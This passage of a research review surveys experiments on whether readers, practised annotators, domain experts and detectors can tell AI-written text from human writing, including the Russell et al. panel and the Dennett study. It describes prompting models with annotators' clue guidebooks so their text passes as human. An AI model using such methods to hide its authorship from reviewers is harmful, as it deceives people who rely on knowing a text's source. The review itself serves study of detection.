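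Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly called the news fake. They attribute the decline to fatigue, which would matter for moderators who read hundreds of posts in a shift. The evidence for fatigue is thin, however, because the median participant rated 12 fragments and three quarters rated no more than 22, so the decline comes from a minority who chose to continue.

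The 87.6% from Wang and colleagues is an average over 21 tests, and accuracy varied widely among them. It was 99.8% on English peer reviews, 80% on summaries of Russian academic papers, and about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia entries. In 16 of the 21 tests, a single person made all the judgments.

### Why the results differ

The readers are the most obvious difference. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they deliberately left out the general public. All 19 of their readers had worked with language models and judged texts in their native language, and even the undergraduates had spent a year or two on research into detecting AI text. They were practised annotators, or close to it. Other experiments with people who often write with AI also report high accuracy. (Professional knowledge of a text's subject is a different kind of expertise,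 and it doesn't necessarily come with any knowledge of how models write.)

But experienced readers do not explain everything, because the same kind of reader scored 50% on some texts and 100% on others.

Seeing two texts side by side also makes the task easier. Imagine that each text gives a reader an impression of how human it sounds, and that human texts score somewhat higher on average but with a lot of overlap. A reader with one text has to decide whether its score is high enough to be human. A reader with a pair only has to pick the higher score. Suppose the scores of the human and AI texts form two bell curves of equal width, *d* standard deviations apart, and the reader has no bias towards either answer. Then:

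accuracy on single texts = Φ(d ÷ 2)

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a reader gets 87.6% of pairs right, *d* is about 1.63, and the same reader should get about 79% of single texts right. By this estimate, judging pairs accounts for roughly 8 points of the nearly 29-percentage-point gap between this study and *TURING*. The true effect could be larger when both texts cover the same topic, because the reader can compare how each writer handled it.

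The results from Wang and colleagues partly support this. Readers saw one text at a time in only two of their tests, scoring 50% on Arabic tweets and 80% on Russian summaries. Both scores were at least 20 points below the best score on pairs in the same language, but the pairs in those languages were mostly news articles. A reader who saw pairs of Arabic summaries scored 82%, hardly better than the reader who judged Russian summaries one at a time. Readers of one set of Chinese student essays scored 97%, even though a pair could contain two human texts or two AI texts.

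Genre clearly affects accuracy, but no genre is easy in every study. Readers judging pairs in Vietnamese were right 80% of the time on news and 51% on Wikipedia entries. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it makes up so much of their training data. They also list a 2024 experiment by Chein and colleagues in which 203 online readers scored 57% on news and 78% on social media comments. The pattern in Arabic was the reverse, with news easy and tweets nearly impossible. Readers in the *TURING* study did better on structured and factual formats than on more complex genres.

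Tweets were probably hard to judge partly because short texts contain few clues. But the Arabic tweets were also in four dialects, and one undergraduate judged all 900, seeing them one at a time. We can't tell from the study how much each of these factors mattered. Length also doesn't explain the poor result on Vietnamese Wikipedia.

Readers' accuracy depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. The researchers asked their readers to write new prompts that told the models to avoid the habits the readers had noticed. These prompts asked for more specific details, fewer bullet points and more variety in length and tone. When the same readers judged new texts from 13 of the collections, their average accuracy fell to 72.5%, even though they knew what the prompts had asked the models to change. Readers could still recognize some of the new texts, for instance by irrelevant hashtags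 on the Arabic tweets or the same "firstly, then, moreover, finally" structure in Chinese essays.

In many of the experiments where readers scored low, the researchers had given the model help from the start. Clark and colleagues showed it three human examples before it wrote anything, Jakesch and colleagues trained their models to write profiles, and Loth and colleagues had theirs write as different personas. Text from a model given only a topic and a request is usually easier to recognise.

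Formatting may also have raised the 87.6%. The AI texts often contained bullet points and the symbols that models use for headings and bold type, while most of the human texts were plain blocks of text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may come from how the human texts were collected and converted. Formatting symbols are also easy to remove, and a reader who relies on them has learned little about the writing itself.

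Text from stronger models is not always harder for readers to recognise. Clark's readers found GPT-3 harder to recognise than GPT-2, and GPT-4o's Arabic tweets were harder to spot than those of Qwen2, a smaller model. But one Italian reader identified every news article by GPT-4o and only 88% of those by Anita, an Italian version of a much smaller model. All six models on JudgeGPT date from 2022 to 2024, so they are too old to show how readers would do with the models of late 2026.

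### Whether feedback helps

Ordinary readers rarely find out whether they guessed correctly that a text was written by AI. A teacher who suspects that a student's essay was may never learn who wrote it, so a wrong idea about AI writing can last for years. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether immediate feedback would correct such ideas.

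Researchers took Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each to continue in the same style. They then cut a passage of about 100 words from the model's continuation and another from the human author's. This produced 672 pairs with similar topics and styles, from which the researchers removed any telltale formatting. Each of 254 native speakers read 17 pairs, chose the passage they thought was human in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Some readers saw the right answer after every pair, while the others got their results only at the end.

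Readers without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and those with feedback 65.1%. Only the readers with feedback improved as they went along. By the calculation above, 65.1% on pairs is equivalent to about 61% on single texts. The gain from feedback is worthwhile given only 17 examples and no instruction, but this accuracy is still too low to justify accusing anyone.

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy, which may matter more in practice. Both groups were about equally confident on average. But among readers without feedback, higher confidence went with lower accuracy, and when they gave the top rating of 7, they were right less than half the time. A person who feels certain that a passage is AI-written could therefore be especially likely to be wrong. With feedback, this pattern disappeared, and the most confident answers were usually right.

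An earlier version, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, suggested that people who don't learn to spot AI writing may at least learn to recognise when they can't. The evidence for this second benefit is weaker than for the first. Feedback clearly removed the harmful link between confidence and error. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy in the feedback group, but this link was not statistically significant.

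Many of the errors came from readers' tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, although they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. Readers without feedback also expected AI writing to be formal and static, which helped them when the AI passage was like that but misled them when the human passage was.

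It is unclear why feedback worked here when it had failed for Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech readers could compare a human and an AI passage on every trial, whereas a reader told that one dating profile was AI-generated has nothing to compare it with. The self-descriptions may also have contained fewer useful clues.

Czech readers who used language models every day were no more accurate than those who rarely used them. The study asked about use of any kind, so this result is weak evidence about people who regularly write with AI and study the results. The readers were also young and well educated, with an average age of 24, and every AI passage came from one version of GPT-4o. Milička and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasted beyond the session or carried over to another model.

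### Arguments and decisions

Stories, profiles and recipes differ considerably from the reasoning that a supervisor has to assess. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) is closer, because people judged written justifications. The researchers gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5. In one scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Each person or model answered yes or no and explained why.

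New readers then judged whether each answer came from a person or an AI, with a small payment for each correct judgment. They were right 64% of the time with the older version of the model and 71% with the newer one. These scores are higher than most others for ordinary readers. But the models were already old when the study appeared, and readers relied partly on length, typing errors and first-person pronouns, which are features of the wording that a model or its user can easily change.

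*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes an experiment in which 647 people saw two decisions, without any accompanying text, and had to say which one an AI had made. The decisions came from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

In most of the games, readers did no better than chance. They did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time because the model always cooperated and people sometimes didn't. In a game that rewarded players for coordinating, readers were right less than half the time. When they also saw the written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

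Readers could barely tell whether a person or a model had made a bare decision, which is about as close as an experiment can get to showing them an idea without any prose. The task was hard partly because a game offers so few options, and people chose all of them at least some of the time. A long argument contains many more choices about what to claim and in what order. Neither experiment shows whether ordinary readers can use those choices to recognise a model's reasoning when the wording no longer reveals its source.

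### How the believed author changes ratings

Readers' beliefs about authorship affect their opinion of a text even when those beliefs are wrong. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied this with short fiction in a paper published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six stories, three by people and three by AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. They told each reader, truthfully or not, whether the author was a person or an AI.

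Participants could not tell AI-written short stories from human-written ones, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers'* (2026). They rated the AI stories highest when they believed a person had written them.

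With only three stories of each kind, the 6% and 8% may depend on which human stories the researchers chose. The label's effect is less open to that objection because it compares the same stories under different labels. A much larger body of evidence also supports it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which people thought less of creative writing when told that an AI had produced it.

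Readers treat arguments similarly. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, they were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed it came from an AI, whatever its real source. Yet in the hardest moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge problem, they agreed with the models' answers more often than with the human ones. Many had evidently assumed that a person had written the answers they liked.

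The direction of cause is uncertain, since a reader may dislike an argument first and then decide that a machine wrote it. Either way, a reviewer's guess about who wrote a report is linked to their opinion of it. If the funder in the first section asks a reviewer whether the trial should go ahead and whether a model wrote the recommendation, one answer may influence the other.

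## Five annotators who misjudged one article in 300

Few of the readers in those experiments had much practice with AI writing. In a paper whose title calls people who often write with ChatGPT "accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text", Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested five people who regularly used language models for writing and editing. The five judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, and their majority vote was wrong about only one, an AI article they took to be human-written.

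### The articles and the annotators

The researchers took 150 nonfiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and the Associated Press. For each article, they gave a model the title, subtitle, section, publication and approximate length, and asked it to write its own version. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, each with 30 human articles and their 30 AI counterparts. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those in the second. Those in the third were paraphrased GPT-4o articles. Those in the last two came from o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one designed to make the articles seem human-written.

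Annotators saw one article at a time, in random order and without its title, and didn't know that the articles came in matched pairs. They labelled each article human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages they had relied on and wrote a paragraph explaining their answer. Nobody told them which answers were right. They earned $2 an article, or roughly $15 to $30 an hour.

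Russell and colleagues recruited annotators through Upwork, a website for freelance work. Five people with varied backgrounds read the first batch, and one, who edited AI-generated text every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right. The other four did little better than chance. To find more people like the top performer, the researchers gave a short test to ten editors and writers who often used language models. The test used five articles that at least three of the original readers had got wrong. Five people passed and read the rest of the batch, and four of them reached the required 54 correct answers out of 60. These four and the original top performer are the practised annotators, whom the paper calls "experts".

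| First batch | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four readers with little or no experience of writing with AI | 56.7% | 52.5% | 4.03 |
| Five practised annotators | 92.7% | 3.3% | 4.39 |

(These false positive rates come from the paper's text. One of its tables gives 51.7% and 4.0% instead. Each difference amounts to a single judgement, and the practised annotators' individual scores average 3.3%.)

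The first batch exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose four of the five practised annotators partly for their high scores on it. On the other four batches, which are a fairer test, the practised annotators individually caught 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones. That is still far better than the ordinary readers did in any of the earlier experiments.

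The paper's title is also stronger than the recruitment supports. Six of the ten recruits used language models often and had the right professional background, but did not meet the standard. One of the four weak readers used chatbots every day, though not for writing, and another was a copywriter who had never used one. Professional reading doesn't seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised only 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Writing with AI probably helps people learn its patterns, but an employer who wanted reliable readers would still have to test them.

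### Individual scores and the majority vote

An article counted as AI-written if at least three of the five annotators said so. For each batch, the table shows how many of the 30 AI articles the annotators caught and, in brackets, how many of the 30 human articles they wrongly flagged.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) |
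| Annotator 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Annotator 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Annotator 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Annotator 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) |
| Majority vote | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) |

None of the five annotators did as well alone as the group did. Annotator 2 wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 human articles in the Claude batch, and Annotator 1 wrongly flagged 7 of 30 in the last batch. Annotator 3, who had qualified with 54 correct answers, caught every Claude article but then only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of the humanized ones. The first three batches gave little warning of this drop, so a reader who passes a test on one model's writing may still fail on the next model's.

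Voting works well when readers are individually good and make different mistakes. If each of five readers flags an article with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance that a majority flags it is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Across all 300 articles, the average annotator caught 86.9% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human ones. A majority vote of five independent readers with those rates would catch about 98% and wrongly flag about 0.2%, which is close to what happened. If the five were as weak as the four inexperienced annotators, their vote would catch 62% and wrongly flag 55%, making it nearly worthless. Shared mistakes, like those Jakesch and colleagues found, would make it even worse.

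A majority vote among five annotators also leaves little room for individual failures. Annotator 3 called every humanized article human, so at least three of the other four had to flag each one, and they did. If Annotator 2 had failed in the same way, the remaining three would all have had to agree, and their individual scores suggest that the vote would have caught only about 84% of the humanized articles.

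The annotators' vote was wrong on only one article, which o1-pro wrote about the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system. The article has formulaic features, such as the quoted claim that a new observatory "isn't just another telescope". But the three annotators who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure didn't find enough of their usual clues in it.

### What the annotators looked for

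Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the practised annotators' explanations by the kinds of clue they mentioned. One explanation could mention several.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What annotators associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also" and frequent lists of three |
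| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few mistakes, dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing with little humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | Tidy, optimistic summaries |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | Invented experts such as "Dr. Emily Carter" |

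The annotators looked for different things, which helps explain why their combined votes corrected individual errors. Only Annotator 1 noticed the recurring names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotator 4 looked at how an article flowed and whether its details were specific, while Annotator 5 often considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech. With o1-pro, annotators also began to look for signs of a human writer. For instance, they noticed that journalists readily repeat "says", while the model tended to use "notes" or "explains".

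The inexperienced readers often looked at the same features as the practised annotators but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the practised annotators knew which words models overuse. They expected people to write more correctly than machines, so they attributed run-on sentences to AI, according to an earlier version of the paper by Russell and colleagues. They also associated a neutral tone with AI, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism.

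When practised annotators mistook human writing for AI writing, half of their explanations mentioned sentence structure, typically because a journalist had written several lists of three or a run of sentences of similar length. Another 31% mentioned vocabulary, since people also use words like "delve". Annotator 2 relied heavily on AI vocabulary but had never used Claude, so didn't know which words it uses most. Annotator 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used plenty of both. This annotator mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches but in 83% of those for the last one.

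These explanations show what the annotators believed they relied on, which may differ from what actually influenced them. They also refer mostly to wording, and a person rewriting the text would probably remove clues such as "testament" and the name Dr. Emily Carter. Originality and the choice of topics have more to do with ideas, but the models were given only a title and subtitle, so they supplied nearly all of the content as well as the prose. The experiment therefore can't show whether the annotators would recognise a model's argument after a person had rewritten it.

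### Paraphrased and humanized articles

For the third batch, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles one sentence at a time. The researchers also had it use names from the matching human article, because the annotators had easily spotted the invented ones. These changes had almost no effect. Individually, the annotators caught 94.7% of the paraphrased articles, slightly more than in the first batch.

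They even mentioned AI vocabulary more often, in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles compared with 70% for the originals. One likely reason is that a model rewording its own text adds more of the words it tends to overuse. On the paraphrased articles, the detection rates of two free detectors that rely on how predictable the wording is fell from 100% to 60% (Binoculars) and 57% (Fast-DetectGPT), while Pangram and GPTZero still detected every one.

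The researchers tried harder to fool the annotators with the humanized batch. They paid each annotator $45 for a list of the clues they used and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-pro the guidebook, along with examples of human and AI articles from the same publication, and told it to write an article that a reader with the guidebook would take for human work. They had already tried simpler methods, such as asking the model to make a finished article sound more human, but Russell, the first author, could still recognise the results as AI-written.

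Humanizing had some effect on individual annotators' accuracy, though the majority vote was right about all 60 articles in this batch. The average annotator labelled 83% of the articles correctly, down from 95% in the first batch, mainly because of Annotator 3. Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they prompted models to avoid the habits their readers had noticed. Russell's annotators also felt less sure, and gave the lowest confidence rating in 15% of their judgements.

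Some clues remained despite the instructions. Humanized articles still used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists did. In an article about a pilot who drops Thanksgiving turkeys to remote homes in Alaska, Annotator 4 found many of the quotations realistic but noticed that the writer kept adding needless narration to them, such as the pilot shrugging and then laughing.

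Pangram caught 90% of the humanized articles, GPTZero 47% and Binoculars 7%. A version of Pangram trained on humanized text caught 97% but wrongly flagged 3 of the 30 human articles. Across all five batches, that version missed one AI article, as the annotators did. It also wrongly flagged four of the 150 human articles, while the annotators flagged none. That difference could easily be luck, so the experiment doesn't show that the annotators were better than the best detector of the time.

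### How far the result carries

The vote's most impressive result is that it labeled none of the 150 human articles as machine-generated. But a group with a true false positive rate of 2% would still make no such mistakes in 150 articles about one time in twenty. If we leave out the first batch, which the researchers had used for selection, a group with a rate of 2.5% would have the same chance of a perfect record on the remaining human articles.

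Even a 2% false positive rate would matter where AI texts are rare. Suppose an editor sends the panel 1,000 articles, of which 10 are AI-written. The panel would catch all or nearly all of the 10, but it would also flag about 20 human articles, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. For a single annotator with the average individual rates, about 86% of flags would be wrong.

These limits also hold only if the panel keeps reading the same kind of text. All 300 articles were polished American journalism or imitations of it, mostly between 500 and 1,000 words long. The human articles had been professionally edited, and some may have contained AI edits that the researchers didn't know about. A forum post has far fewer words to judge, and no quotations or conclusion in the usual journalistic style.

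Russell and colleagues tried fiction in a pilot with the first five readers, using stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The top performer caught 96.7% of the AI stories, but the paper's appendix lists a false positive rate of 93.3%, which would mean this reader also flagged nearly every human story. That is hard to reconcile with the accompanying text, which says that readers did better on stories than on articles and that many of the differences were superficial, such as slang and capital letters. The column may instead show the share of human stories that readers identified correctly. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the pilot is poor evidence about fiction.

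Another limitation is that the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all date from 2024. Some of the clues were already disappearing during the study. For example, o1-pro tended to use the names of real people, so annotators could no longer rely on names like Emily and Sarah to spot generated text. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with practised annotators and 2026 models.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), one of the closest recent studies, participants recognised only 43% of posts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small Google model had altered, and wrongly flagged about 22% of the human ones. Asking the models not to sound like AI made little difference. But most of these posts began as human writing, so recognising them is a different task from recognising articles that a model wrote from scratch.

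*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that human raters were good at spotting AI-generated answers to online surveys. It attributes this to the people who submitted them not trying to hide it, and predicts that the advantage will be temporary. Outside experiments, no one can check whether readers are right in many cases. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse books about AI of being AI-written. Many readers of such books probably use language models every day, but the study leaves open whether their accusations show skill or are mistakes.

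Cost limits where anyone could use such a panel. Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per judgement, including bonuses, so a vote by five annotators costs about $14 per article. They estimate that an annotator can read and label 8 to 12 articles an hour. At those rates, a five-person panel would cost around $14,100 for 1,000 articles and take at least 400 hours in total. Desai and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers from the 2025 experiment, put the price for 1,000 documents of similar length at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

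In 2025, people could explain their verdicts, unlike the detectors, which made the price easier to justify. General-purpose models could already give reasons, but their verdicts were too inaccurate to rely on. When Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the annotators' guidebook and asked it to reason before answering, it caught 78% of the AI articles but only 3% of the humanized ones, and it wrongly flagged 11% of the human articles.

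Newer models have largely removed that advantage. In a test by Desai and colleagues on a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which also quotes the passages behind its verdict. Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, used 100 of the 300 annotated articles, including the annotators' explanations, to help train a detector that marks suspicious passages and gives reasons for each. It caught only 64% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

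Paying people $14 per article may still make sense when their judgement could decide whether someone is accused. The employer would have to keep testing the annotators on articles known to be written by current models, since Annotator 3 got no feedback and may never have noticed a problem.

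## Experts judging arguments in their own field

In most experiments so far, subject experts have done only moderately better than chance at telling model reasoning from human reasoning, and some have done no better than chance. Russell's five annotators knew how models write, whatever the subject of the article. Many reviewers instead know the subject. A cardiologist who reads a report on a heart drug may know little about chatbots, but she can tell whether the report cites the right trials and answers the objections a specialist would raise. If models reason differently from people, that knowledge should help her notice.

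### The Dennett experiment

One of the earliest close tests used the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave GPT-3 extra training on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will, and he wrote answers of 40 to 122 words. The model answered each question four times.

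The researchers discarded model answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They kept the rest without picking the best, trimmed them to roughly the length of Dennett's own answers, and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

Readers saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's. The main group was 25 experts on his work, most of whom had read more than 1,000 pages of it. The researchers predicted that these experts would be right at least 80% of the time. They also tested readers of a philosophy blog and ordinary participants. Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of Dennett, and they had to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher".

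| Readers | Number | Picked Dennett's answer | Equivalent accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 77% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 75% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 55% |

A score of 51% is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, though it would be about chance with only two. A reader could score 50% by always ruling out three of the machine's answers and guessing between the remaining two.

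The bell curves used earlier to compare single texts with pairs give the equivalents in the last column. Dennett's answer wins only if it seems more like Dennett than all four others. If it makes an impression of strength *x*, each machine answer falls below it with probability Φ(*x*), so all four do with probability Φ(*x*)⁴. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives:

accuracy with five answers = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*) Φ(*x*)⁴ d*x*

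Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and *d* is again the distance between the human and machine texts. A score of 51% means that *d* is about 1.05, which would give 77% on pairs and 70% on single texts. The predicted 80% would have meant about 93% on pairs. The experts could therefore recognise Dennett better than chance, but much less well than the researchers expected.

Part of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, scoring 80% and 76%. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model generally used their surnames. The experts averaged 44% on the other eight questions.

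On two questions, more experts chose a machine answer than chose Dennett's own. One asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Of the 25 experts, 5 chose his answer, 11 chose the machine answer that some robots already have beliefs, and 8 chose another machine answer.

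The experts' mistake was understandable, because some of Dennett's early work suggests a generous view of whether machines have beliefs. He later wished he had added a sentence about chess computers, which he regarded as very limited agents. Among ordinary participants, 18 of 47 (38%) picked his answer to this question. That is a higher share than among the experts, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

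On the other question, about free will, eight experts chose Dennett's answer and eleven chose a machine answer that distinguished several types of freedom. Compatibilists, who believe that people can be free even if physical causes determine everything they do, commonly make such distinctions. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer sounded like him.

On these questions, the experts seem to have looked for Dennett's position, which a model trained on his books could supply. The origin of the ideas is hard to determine because the model generated the answers, but much of the philosophy in them came from Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that the word sequences the model shared with his works were mostly stock phrases, so it was not simply copying him.

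Knowledge of Dennett did help experts reject some of the model's answers. Only one expert chose an answer that described his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* as due out the next year. Another answer compared treating an animal badly to treating a stone badly. Experts gave it an average of 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett, while ordinary participants gave it 2.2 for resemblance to a real philosopher.

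The blog readers scored almost as well as the experts, although only 18% of them had read more than 1,000 pages of Dennett. Most had advanced degrees in philosophy, so general training may have been enough, or the experts' extra reading may have helped too little to detect in a sample of 25.

A reviewer would usually face a harder task than the experts did, because most reviewers have read nothing by the person whose report they are judging and can't judge whether an argument is typical of its author. Someone who wanted to pass off a model's work would also generate several answers and submit the best. But GPT-3's answers were only a paragraph long, and a longer argument would have given the experts more to examine.

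### Clinicians, lecturers, coaches and researchers

The April 2026 systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* collects 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Several, including the one on German lecturers mentioned earlier, tested professionals on the kind of document they deal with at work:

| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 German university lecturers | Excerpts resembling theses and other academic writing | Recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
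| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Research manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 5 medical professionals | Reports on spinal scans | 78% correct |
| 2 raters of physiotherapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

The lecturers wrongly flagged 36% of the human texts as model-generated, so they were little better than the weak judge in the first section. The surgeons' result suggests that longer texts aren't necessarily easier to judge.

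The review concludes that people don't reliably beat chance, but its method makes them look somewhat worse than they are. It calculates the uncertainty of each result from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one judged, so it doesn't count the two physiotherapy raters as clearly better than chance, even though they were right almost every time. Their result is weak evidence about other raters, though, because there were only two of them.

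*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists. They read letters to a newspaper's mental health column, each with one reply by the column's expert and one by GPT-4. The researchers gave the model 20 earlier columns to draw on and removed obvious signs of AI writing, such as bullet points. The clinicians identified the source 45% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. But the test covered only six letters, and the researchers stopped recruiting early for lack of time and money.

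In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes* (Wachholz, Manno and colleagues, 2025), six coaches from elite sport compared two half-marathon plans for a beginner, one by an American running coach and one by ChatGPT. Four of the six identified the AI plan correctly, though the paper's summary describes professional coaches as "often unable" to tell such plans apart. If six people guessed at random, at least four would be right about a third of the time, so the study provides almost no evidence about coaches' ability in either direction.

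Studies of research abstracts provide more judgements, and one tested recent models. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract for each of 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, including the originals. They recognised 49% of the AI abstracts and 62% of the human ones. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human 60% of the time, almost as often as the human ones.

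The urologists who felt confident were no more likely to be right, and the group agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance. Only one of the eight held a senior post, so the study provides little evidence about the most experienced specialists.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 33 readers with a background in machine learning to label abstracts as human-written, AI-generated, or human-written and then AI-edited. The readers were right on 35 of 98 abstracts, or 36%, compared with 33% for guessing. Of the 33 abstracts that a model had written from the full paper, they labeled 20 human-written and only 3 AI-generated. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old.

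### Comparing specialists with outsiders

These results don't show whether subject knowledge itself makes a difference, because the experts weren't compared with similar readers who lacked it. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, 2025) includes that comparison. Twenty-two medical experts, most of them paediatricians, and 13 humanities scholars each read two pairs of German medical papers. In each pair, a doctoral student wrote one paper and ChatGPT wrote the other from the same title and outline.

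The medical experts were right 72% of the time and the humanities scholars 65%. The 69 decisions in total are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the medical experts, or a small disadvantage. The medical experts were right 75% of the time on topics close to their specialty and 68% on less familiar ones, a difference that could also be due to chance.

Only three of the 187 reasons participants gave for their decisions concerned errors of content, and all three came from medical experts. Most were about wording, repetition, layout and whether the text had a clear thread. Whether a text has a clear thread partly concerns reasoning, but a literary scholar can notice a repetitive argument about diabetes without knowing any medicine.

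Two other studies found similar results. Doru cites a 2024 experiment in which 140 college instructors also chose correctly between pairs of essays 70% of the time, and familiarity with the subject made no significant difference. In *DEDICAITE*, academics recognised about 65% of texts, although only 11% had a text on a familiar topic. Among academics from outside the humanities, accuracy was 75% with specific instructions and 59% without. Knowing a little about how models write may therefore help more than years of studying the subject, which would be consistent with the practised annotators' success.

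The experiments may still underestimate what an expert can do, because most of them tested reading alone. Doru's participants had a week to decide but were told not to do extensive research, and Dennett's readers could not look anything up. Outside an experiment, a specialist can check whether a cited study exists and supports the claim.

Readers who don't check citations can be misled. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), people compared the logic of an AI text and a human text on the same topic. Some of those who preferred the AI text praised it for citing relevant research, but the model had invented the studies. Invented references are a useful sign that a model wrote a text, though a model with access to real papers can cite those instead.

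### Good work as a sign of a human author

Experts may do poorly because they assume that a person wrote the better text. If a reader always does this when comparing a human text with a model's, their accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the human text seems better. That share is high while models are weak, 50% once they are as good as people, and below 50% once they are better.

The Swedish clinicians fit this pattern. They rated the AI advice slightly higher than the experts' for emotional empathy, at 3.45 against 3.05 out of 5. But they gave 4.12 to advice they thought an expert had written and 2.42 to advice they thought AI had written. In 94% of cases, they preferred the reply they believed came from an expert. If they assumed that good advice came from people, their 45% accuracy is what we would expect when the model's advice was slightly better.

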